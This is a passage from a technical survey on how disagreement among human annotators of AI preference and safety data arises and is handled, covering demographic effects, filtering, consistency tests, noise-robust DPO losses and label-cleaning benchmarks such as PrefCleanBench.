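The share of variation that age explains is also small. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, and a yes-or-no choice that splits evenly has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, so the share is

0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4%

A figure as small as 4% can therefore reflect a difference that a developer would care about. In this two-group setting, the 1.7% maximum that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report for DICES would correspond to a gap of about 13 points.

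Age can also be useless for prediction when the gap between age groups is just as wide. If 80% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer the short response, the best guess is "short" for everyone, so knowing someone's age doesn't improve the guess. If the two groups are the same size, that guess is right 70% of the time.

Averaging over many people makes the group difference visible because individual differences partly cancel out. If the part of a label that demographics can't explain has variance σ², its variance in an average over n people is σ² / n, while the difference between the groups stays the same size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why studies have reached opposite conclusions. When they trained language models to predict labels, demographic information did not improve accuracy on individual labels, which was 58.3% without it and 58.0% or 56.5% with it,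 depending on the method. But it reduced the squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who would find a text offensive, from 0.120 to 0.095 or 0.075.

The improvement in predicted shares may overstate how much the models learned about groups. A model given only the text may predict the same yes or no for every annotator, which makes its predicted share 0 or 1. A model also given varied profiles can vary its answers, and their average will usually be closer to the true share even if the profiles carry no information. Testing with shuffled profiles, like the random groups in Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues' experiment, would show how much of the improvement comes from information in the profiles and how much comes from varied answers alone.

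### Recruiting annotators

A developer who wants labels that reflect the public still has good reason to recruit a varied group of annotators. If everyone in the example were under 40, the labels would show 60% support for the short response instead of 50%, and collecting more labels from people under 40 would not correct the error.

But one person per group is not enough. In the lynching-tree conversation, a single Black annotator would have had a 30% chance of not calling it unsafe. Even ten people per group can mislead. With ten younger and ten older people in the necklace example, the sample would show no age gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, about a quarter of the time.

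Since the differences depend on the content, developers could also focus on the texts where an annotator's background matters most. Maurer and colleagues suggest making sure that many women of different backgrounds label texts with slurs aimed at women, while less controversial items may need no special treatment. If certain texts go to certain groups by accident, however, the results can be misleading. In one of the datasets, texts with misspellings and non-standard words happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful, and the model showed an effect of religion that was probably an artefact.

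Balancing annotator demographics also can't replace recording who gave each label. The Orlikowski experiments suggest that, for most people, a few dozen of their own past labels predict their next one better than their age, gender, ethnicity and education do.

### Filters that remove some groups more than others

Quality checks can undo careful recruitment. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES annotators, and the counts they give show who was removed.

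| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

If the filter had nothing to do with gender, a gap this wide between men and women would arise by chance about one time in 25. The men may have done worse work. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, habits that have little to do with a sincere view about safety.

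But Homan and colleagues, who describe the filtering for the full DICES collection, also list unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a warning sign. Researchers inspected each flagged person's answers before removing anyone, which offers some protection. Still, filtering on disagreement could remove some of the group differences the dataset is meant to show. Developers can reduce this risk by relying on speed, attention checks and repeated questions instead, and by publishing the share of each group that the filter removed.

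### Majority votes

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label in eight tasks from three datasets. In many of the tasks, a significant proportion of annotators had agreement scores of only 0 to 0.4 with the majority. Some of them may have labelled carelessly, but the scores also differed significantly between demographic groups, so the majority label represented some groups better than others.

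The lynching-tree figures show how this happens. Suppose a large pool of annotators is 80% White and 20% Black, and the two groups call the conversation unsafe at the rates in DICES. The overall share is

0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 70% ≈ 43%

so the majority label is "not unsafe", although 70% of the Black annotators said otherwise. Black annotators would have to make up more than 41% of this pool before the majority label changed. Recruiting a group that matches the population doesn't solve the problem, because a minority in the population is then a minority in the pool as well. A soft label of 0.43 at least preserves the fact that many people objected, though it doesn't show who they were.

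Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz recommend that developers release every annotator's labels, along with demographic information where they can do so responsibly. In the data that Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues used, age, gender, ethnicity and education together were enough to single out some annotators, so publishing these details could make those people identifiable.

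## How can a mistake be told from a real difference of preference?

An unusual label may be a mistake or a sincere minority view, and knowing the annotator's age or gender isn't enough to tell which. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a person reports and their own judgment. This is the own-preference standard from the necklace example.

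The definition assumes that every annotator has a judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't have one, and that developers should check whether responses express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later researchers concluded that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering a "don't know" option changes the distribution of answers a great deal.

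Even people who care about a question may work out their preference on the spot. Psychologists found that people sometimes choose option A over option B but score B higher when asked for numbers. They also react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research to distinguish four kinds of response. The examples come from PRISM, whose annotators scored chatbot replies out of 100. Each row lists one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt at different times.

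| Kind | What it is | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
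| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real taste or value, perhaps a weakly formed one | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Carl's misclick would be a measurement artifact. The Kanye West scores are harder to call mistakes, because a neutral reply can reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

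### Four tests of consistency

A genuine preference should survive changes that have nothing to do with it. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to check:

- **Time:** show the same item again later.
- **Wording:** show an equivalent item in different words.
- **Order:** swap the positions of the two responses.
- **Related items:** see whether the annotator takes a coherent position across several items about the same value.

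For a choice between two responses, the score on a repeat test is the share of repeated pairs on which the annotator picks the same response. Five annotators who judged many pairs like the necklace pair would get these scores on average:

| Annotator | Repeated in the same order | Repeated in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the response on the left | 100% | 0% |
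| Leans towards long responses, choosing them 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Always prefers short responses | 100% | 100% |
| Likes short responses, but thinks "more helpful" means "more thorough" and always picks the long one | 100% | 100% |

The order test identifies the person who always clicks on the left. The person who leans towards long responses is harder to identify, because their score of 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, this person would score 50% or less about 18% of the time.

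Repeats are fairly cheap. In their costing example, a developer who buys 10,000 labels at $0.50 each can repeat 5% of them for another $250. They advise leaving at least 20 other items between the two showings of an item so that annotators don't answer from memory.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people after three days, and they repeated 68% of their choices. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 58.6% (17 of 29) of those marked "slightly better", so the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model.

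That may have discarded useful labels. Annotators could switch to "about the same", which counted as a change, so someone answering at random would have repeated their answer less than 50% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a slight preference should also be less repeatable than a strong one.

### How common are inconsistent ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two ratings were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

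Both figures include differences that need no special explanation. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Someone who gives different scores to two different replies isn't contradicting themselves. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. It was 54.9% in a robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold.

The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 annotators and only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged the prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. The published breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", an annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected.

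A better estimate from the same data is 11.6%, or 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings. In 47 of these, the annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the annotator rated the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

Even this estimate depends on the researcher's reading of the prompts. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help operating a nuclear reactor unsafely. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to wording. But the average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so the annotators as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher missed.

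The strictest test used PRISM cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. In 44 of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but weakly formed preference.

The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that 57% of annotators' ratings reflect no preference. The researchers also inferred each cause partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This made it almost certain that greetings and similar small talk would be classed as non-attitudes, as all 18 such cases were. But annotators could have real preferences about greetings, because PRISM had them score replies within conversations, and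 "Hi there! How can I help you today?" might be a good opening but an irritating reply later on.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

To see whether inconsistency affects the combined result, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator a score for each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

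They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. On average, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did.

They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when only from the less consistent half. Drawing from a random half would probably have changed some verdicts too, but they don't give that comparison.

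A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people would repeat their ratings. Suppose an annotator spreads their ratings from 0 to 100 within every theme, according to how serious each request is, and would give the same ratings next month. Their ratio would be about 1, the same as for someone who rates at random. A person who rates every privacy prompt 20 and every self-harm prompt 90 would have a ratio of zero. The filter could therefore favour people who rate by topic over those who consider the details of each request.

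The researchers also found that age, ethnicity, gender, education, income, politics and several psychological measures had no clear effect on the ratio among 97 annotators, although a sample this small could miss weak effects. Of the variation these characteristics left unexplained, about 51% lay between themes and only 11% between annotators. Because the problem depends so much on the topic, removing whole annotators is a poorly targeted remedy.

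### Consistent misreadings

Consistency tests can't catch an annotator who misunderstands the question the same way every time. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. All three could pass every retest while judging different things. Their disagreement could look like a difference in values even if they would agree once the developer defined the word.

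Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. Developers can also replace "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether a response is accurate, complete and clearly written. If disagreement disappears with the narrower questions, the annotators probably interpreted "helpful" differently. This test works only if the new instructions clarify the question without dictating the answer. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced agreement by having annotators apply a rule instead of their own opinions.

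### Asking annotators for their reasons

A person's explanation can reveal a misreading that their label doesn't show. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset that Chew and colleagues later analysed. Four annotators labelled how two sentences relate, gave their reasons, and later reviewed everyone's reasons anonymously. A label on an item counted as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own reason for it.

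In one example, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked this as a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5. On review, the same annotator rejected that reason, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority vote among those three would have kept the label.

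The annotators originally gave 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (15%) were errors by this definition. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed explanations that the annotators who wrote them had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, although filtering by colleagues' approval itself raises agreement. Even after annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes, the items still had 1.5 labels each on average, so much of the disagreement did not come from mistakes.

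In adjudication, annotators discuss a disputed item and settle on one label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead allowed an item to have several labels and kept the judgments anonymous. Annotators could still change their minds after reading a persuasive explanation, so a rejected label wasn't always a mistake when it was first given.

Explanations also help software find errors. When GPT-4 ranked the labels by how poorly their explanations supported them, 46 of its top 100 were errors, close to the 47 found using colleagues' judgments. The three specialised methods that did not use explanations found 18 to 24, compared with about 15 for random guessing.

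Nobody has shown that the procedure works equally well for preference labels. "I wanted a quick answer" is a sensible reason for choosing the short necklace response, while "I thought the user had asked for a buying guide" shows that Ed misread the request. But an annotator who gives a weak reason may still have a real preference.

### Items with known answers

Developers can also mix in items that have a clear answer, such as the comparison between 43 and 33 as answers to 17 + 26. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were. It included pairs of identical responses to check attention and repeated some pairs later in the opposite order to check consistency.

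An annotator who fails several of these known-answer items is probably careless or confused about the task. But passing them all doesn't validate a particular judgment of taste, because the annotator may still have no opinion about necklaces.

Some apparent disagreement comes from missing labels. In the data behind *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts. Comparing only those texts raised that annotator's agreement with the others roughly fivefold. A developer who had already merged the annotators' labels could not have discovered this.

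### The annotator's state

Fatigue or distress can also change what people choose. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked disagreement across successive batches of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. From the start, annotators often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral, which the researchers attribute to indirect language. In batches five to seven, disagreement rose across every combination of labels. The researchers attribute this rise to annotators labelling on "autopilot" and working at different times.

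Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry about a change that wouldn't increase disagreement at all. They propose that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many people work under the same conditions, their preferences could all move in the same direction:

recorded share = usual share + (share of labels given under strain × change caused by strain)

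Suppose annotators normally split 50–50 on a pair. If 20% of the labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, then the recorded share for that reply is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the extra three points.

The resulting score gap is only ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12. But if β is 0.1 in the formula for training the assistant, this gap multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by about 3.3. A repeat test might not reveal the problem either, since an annotator under the same strain both times may give the same answer.

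Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether annotators' preferences drift during a session or after many distressing prompts, and whether several annotators' preferences change at the same time. The check would need to account for changes in topic, model and instructions. If no drift remained after that, their hypothesis would be weaker.

There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but the idea that this strain has changed preference labels is so far only a hypothesis without direct evidence. The planned pilot can't supply that evidence, because it measures the emotional style of three versions of an AI model, and GPT-4o rather than human annotators rated the new comparisons used in the model's preference training. A convincing test would follow individual annotators over time.

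### Should developers keep inconsistent labels?

Pluralist methods try to preserve disagreement instead of merging it into one view. Ghafouri and colleagues object that these methods assume there are preferences to preserve. Suppose 100 people compare a long response with a short one. Forty-eight prefer the long one, 12 prefer the short one, and 40 have no preference and click at random. The random clicks add about 20 labels to each side, so the recorded split is about 68 to 32. About 20 of the 32 labels for the short response are random clicks, so a method that treats all 32 as a minority view would mostly preserve noise.

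Removing inconsistent annotators can distort the result too. Suppose 40 annotators always prefer short responses, while 60 lean towards long ones and choose them 75% of the time. Over many pairs, 45% of the labels favour long responses. Removing everyone who repeats fewer than 80% of their choices is likely to leave only the first group. All the labels will then favour short responses, even though most of the original annotators leaned towards long ones.

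Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% tendency is a weak preference and that developers can defensibly train on it. They also acknowledge that strict thresholds may discard valid labels. Their case for exclusion is strongest for people who have no preference, but a short repeat test often can't distinguish these people from ambivalent ones.

How people read the responses may give another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between two responses at least twice disagreed more often with others. They were probably undecided rather than careless, so removing them for disagreeing would lose some of the annotators who compared the responses most closely.

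It would be simpler to let annotators answer "unsure" or "no preference", as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. Developers could then separate these answers from firm choices without inferring indifference from contradictions. For existing labels, the best evidence would come from comparing a reward model trained on all the annotators with one trained on the consistent half and one trained on a random half of the same size. Ghafouri and colleagues trained no reward model on their filtered data, so they didn't test whether filtering would improve one.

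## What happens when disagreement is corrected as label noise?

Many researchers assume that each pair has a correct label, treat any other label as noise, and use statistics to recover the correct one. They don't try to separate mistakes from real differences of preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, groups disagreement with mistakes and offers one formula for both. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human subjectivity as a source of noise and says that neither more data nor better curation can easily remove it.

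Suppose 100 people compare the two necklace responses and 80 choose the short one. The other 20 may have misread the prompt or clicked on the wrong response, or they may like long answers. The labels are the same in either case, and most corrections produce the same result.

### Estimating each annotator's skill

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of doctors who had recorded different answers about the same patients. It needs several labels per item and a record of who gave each one. For preference labels, a simplified version works like this:

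1. Take the majority choice on every pair as a first guess at the correct label.
2. Calculate how often each annotator matches these guesses, and call that share a.
3. Vote again, but give each annotator a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five annotators like the second. Someone who clicks at random gets a weight of zero, which is an advantage over a plain majority vote, where random clicks count as much as anyone else's votes.

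The method assumes that every pair has one correct label, that annotators err independently, and that each person's skill stays the same from pair to pair. Crowd A, in which everyone shares one taste and errs 20% of the time, fits these assumptions. In crowd B, a fifth of the people have exactly the opposite taste. Their votes almost never match the estimated label, so their a is close to zero and their weight is strongly negative. The method therefore counts their votes for the long necklace response as evidence for the short one.

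A developer who looks at the estimates before using them could notice the problem, because random clickers score near 50%, not far below it.

### Finding errors without knowing who gave the label

Most large preference datasets have one label per pair, which rules out Dawid and Skene's method. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the labels and a model's predictions:

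1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, rotating until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, set a threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. Flag an example if the model's probability for a different class passes that class's threshold and is the highest to do so.
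4. Use the counts to estimate how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, remove the likely errors, and train again.

The method found several wrong labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits presumed to be error-free, but a digit has a right answer. Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has one true label, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. That is reasonable for photographs, where people confuse a leopard with a jaguar more often than with a bathtub. In a preference dataset the only classes are "left is better" and "right is better", so the second assumption implies that the necklace pair is no more likely to be mislabeled than the sum.

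To see what happens to a minority taste, imagine a dataset in which every pair splits people 80–20 and the popular response is equally often on the left and on the right. A well-trained model gives the popular response 80%. Among the pairs labelled "left", the model's average probability for "left" is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

and that is the threshold for both classes. Every minority label belongs to a pair where the model gives the other response 80%, so the method flags all of them. It reports a noise rate of 20% whether the minority misclicked or meant it.

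### Two losses that allow for mistakes

Developers can also change the loss instead of the data. Two well-known methods modify the standard DPO loss using a number e, the share of labels that the developer believes are reversed.

The conservative loss, which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, mixes in the flipped label with weight e:

conservative loss = (1 − e) × loss(label as given) + e × loss(label flipped)

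Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the flipped label instead and rescale the result:

robust loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as given) − e × loss(label flipped)] / (1 − 2e)

If a share q of annotators choose the short response, averaging each loss over all of them gives the probability that the trained model should assign to "short is better":

conservative target = (1 − e)q + e(1 − q)

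robust target = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

For the 80–20 split with e = 0.2, the conservative target is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, and the robust target is 0.6 / 0.6 = 100%. Other splits with the same e come out as follows:

| Annotators choosing the short response | Plain DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 100% |
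| 90% | 90% | 74% | 117% |

The two losses shift preference splits in opposite directions. The conservative loss assumes each label has only an 80% chance of being correct, which moves every split towards 50–50, so it overstates a 20% minority as 32%. This can still be useful when each pair has a single label, because it stops the model from becoming certain based on that label alone.

The robust loss reverses the effect of random flips. If everyone preferred the short response and random errors flipped 20% of the labels, the data would show an 80–20 split, and the robust loss would correctly recover the 100%. But if 20% of people actually prefer the long response, the same calculation removes their preference. The impossible 117% in the last row means that e is too high for that pair. Only 10% of its labels favour the long response, so 20% can't be mistakes. The loss then has no minimum,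 and training can widen the score gap indefinitely.

Neither the conservative loss nor the robust loss restores variety to the assistant's answers. In the ideal solution with β = 0.1, plain DPO multiplies the odds of the short answer by 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. The conservative loss still multiplies them by about 1,900, and the robust loss puts no limit on how large the multiplier can get.

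Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that accidents flip each label with the same probability e, that e is below one half, and that the developer knows e. The correction needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as much data as training on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much when e is 0.2 and 25 times as much when e is 0.4.

The formula erases the minority when the developer sets e to the rate of disagreement instead of the rate of slips. If people misclick 5% of the time and the developer sets e to 0.05, the robust target for the 80–20 split is 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 83%, and a minority of 17% remains. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning e by checking which value works best on held-out data. But held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same slips and the same tastes, so this check can't separate them.

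### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually test noise correction by reversing some labels themselves. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had a small model, GPT-2 large, write endings for film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to decide which of two endings was more positive. They kept only pairs with a clear winner, reversed 40% of the labels, and trained on the result. Training with clean labels scored 0.99. With the reversed labels, plain DPO scored 0.88, the conservative loss 0.83 and the robust loss 0.99.

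This is good evidence that the robust loss works as derived when its assumptions hold. The researchers ensured that they held by using one classifier's labels as the truth and choosing at random which labels to make wrong.

They also trained on Anthropic's dataset without adding any errors. With e = 0.1 and GPT-4 as the judge, the robust loss improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for the conservative loss. Nobody knows which of the dataset's labels were mistakes, so the robust loss may have done better because it corrected for errors or because it pushed the model harder towards responses that most annotators and GPT-4 both like.

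Deliberately added label errors harm ordinary training. *PORT* (2026) reports that plain DPO's score on Anthropic's data fell from 0.45 with 20% label noise to 0.38 with 40%. On average, though, random errors at these rates weaken a preference without reversing it. For example, flipping a quarter of the labels turns a unanimous preference into a 75–25 split, which shrinks the score gap but leaves the same response ahead.

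*PORT* includes a second kind of noise, in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the score gap between the responses, and describes this as systematic annotation error. But the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that people will disagree when two responses are close in score, so it seems strange to call that disagreement an error.

Label errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. With 20% or more of the labels reversed, Dr. DPO, a method that models noise explicitly, did worse than plain DPO. A group of annotators who sincerely prefer short answers would produce much the same pattern.

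Correction can also make results worse when there is little to correct. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) reports that its robust method did slightly worse than the alternatives at the lower of two noise levels and better at the higher one. The main comparison in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses AI-written labels with no deliberately added errors, and the conservative loss did worse than plain DPO in 18 of 21 tests.

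Cho and colleagues propose sorting pairs into three kinds instead of two. Their method first trains with plain DPO, then compares each label with the model's current preference. If the two agree strongly, it reinforces the label, and if they conflict strongly, it trains on the opposite label. If the model has no clear preference, it treats the pair as a tie and discourages a large gap between the two responses. The method beat plain DPO in 60.5% of comparisons on average. The tie category is an improvement because it allows for pairs with no winner. But on the necklace pair, a model that has learned the majority's preference would conflict with the 20 labels for the long response, and the method would tend to reverse them.

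### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

Many developers remove or flip suspicious labels before training instead of changing the loss. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO, and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model.

Eight of the methods look for wrong labels with other models, in three ways:

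- **AI judge:** GPT-4o scores both responses, and a label is suspect if the rejected response scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** eight reward models learn from the dataset itself. The labels with the smallest average gap between the chosen and the rejected response are suspect. Yeh and Li tried cutting off the lowest 10, 20, 30 and 40%.
- **Voting:** six public reward models score both responses, and a label is suspect if most of them, or in a stricter version all of them, prefer the rejected one.

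The other five select data by features such as prompt complexity. The table gives average scores for the first three approaches, and the voting scores are for the majority version. Scores in different columns aren't comparable.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
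| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs whose labels most of the six models voted against gave the best average score on all four datasets. Flipping those labels instead helped on Anthropic's data but halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

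Removing the suspect labels worked better than flipping them, which suggests that they weren't all simply reversed. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and some of the labels were correct. Removal therefore seems to help partly by discarding poor prompts, so a higher score after cleaning doesn't prove that the discarded labels were wrong.

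One result is especially hard to explain if the removed labels were simply wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models voted against cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing every pair that a majority voted against, which includes those same pairs, raised the score by more than two points.

Majority-vote removal raised the average score on Anthropic's data and on PKU-SafeRLHF for all five base models that Yeh and Li tried, but on HelpSteer2 it lowered the score for three of the five.

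### Models grading models

PrefCleanBench defines success as a higher score from another reward model, or a win or tie according to GPT-4o on 200 test prompts. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and majority-vote removal still mostly scored highest. They also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments on 50 examples. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual scorer produced the result.

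They don't rule out a preference that the models share. Suppose all six voting models and the scoring model prefer short answers to questions like the necklace one. The vote would remove the 20 labels for the long response, leaving only the 80 labels for the short one. The trained assistant would write short answers, and the scoring model would give them high scores. The reward-gap filter would remove the same labels without any outside models. Reward models trained on the 80–20 data give the minority labels a negative gap, so removing the lowest 20% of labels removes exactly that group.

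Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for whether preference data is correct. Their benchmark therefore can't count how many bad labels a filter catches or how many good ones it discards. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

### What does a noise rate of 48% mean?

Researchers often justify cleaning a dataset by estimating how much noise it contains. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, the open-source software for confident learning, on five public datasets.

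| Dataset | Who labelled it | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| Anthropic-HH | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The 47.8% figure for SHP probably arose because the software's model could barely predict the labels. A model that does little better than guessing contradicts about half of them, whether they are right or wrong. If random accidents had reversed 47.8% of the labels, the dataset would be almost useless, since by the formula above a developer would need about 500 times as much data to compensate.

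The researchers' task setup may have made prediction harder. They list 321,600 examples for Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in Yeh and Li's version, which suggests that they split each pair and labelled the two responses separately as good or bad. A model would then have to predict whether a response was preferred without seeing the other one, and a decent response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled.

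Other estimates for Anthropic's data are quite different. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues got their best results with e at 10%, the lowest value they tried, and Yeh and Li put the noise at 20% to 30%. Bai and colleagues' agreement rate of about 63% gives e ≈ 25% if everyone errs equally often on every pair, since (1 − e)² + e² = 0.63. As with crowds A and B, though, opposite tastes could produce the same agreement. *ROPO* (2024) cites noise levels of 20% to 40% across many studies, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5% to 20% as sufficient for most real data.

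When tastes differ, an estimate of label noise measures how often labels depart from the choice a model or another annotator would have made. It includes annotators' mistakes, minority views, close calls and the model's own errors. A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. If annotators consistently reward responses with fake web links, a model can learn to predict those labels, and the software won't flag them.

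Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept part of this point in *CleanRM*. They note that the noise rate of an individual example generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone, so their method also needs a few clean labels, from expert checks or repeated annotation. It estimates how likely each label is to be wrong by matching the corrected labels to clean labels on similar texts. It then applies a version of the robust loss with a separate noise rate for each example.

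In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They say that both are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important, yet they give the practical response as the "true preference" and count annotators who choose empathy as a source of noise. In such cases, the people who supply the "clean" labels decide whose preference counts as correct.

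### When is correction justified?

Correcting labels is easiest to defend when the developer can say what makes a label correct, as with arithmetic or labels meant to follow written guidelines.

Careless labels are also worth removing, whatever the subject, as long as there is evidence of carelessness other than disagreement, such as failed attention checks.

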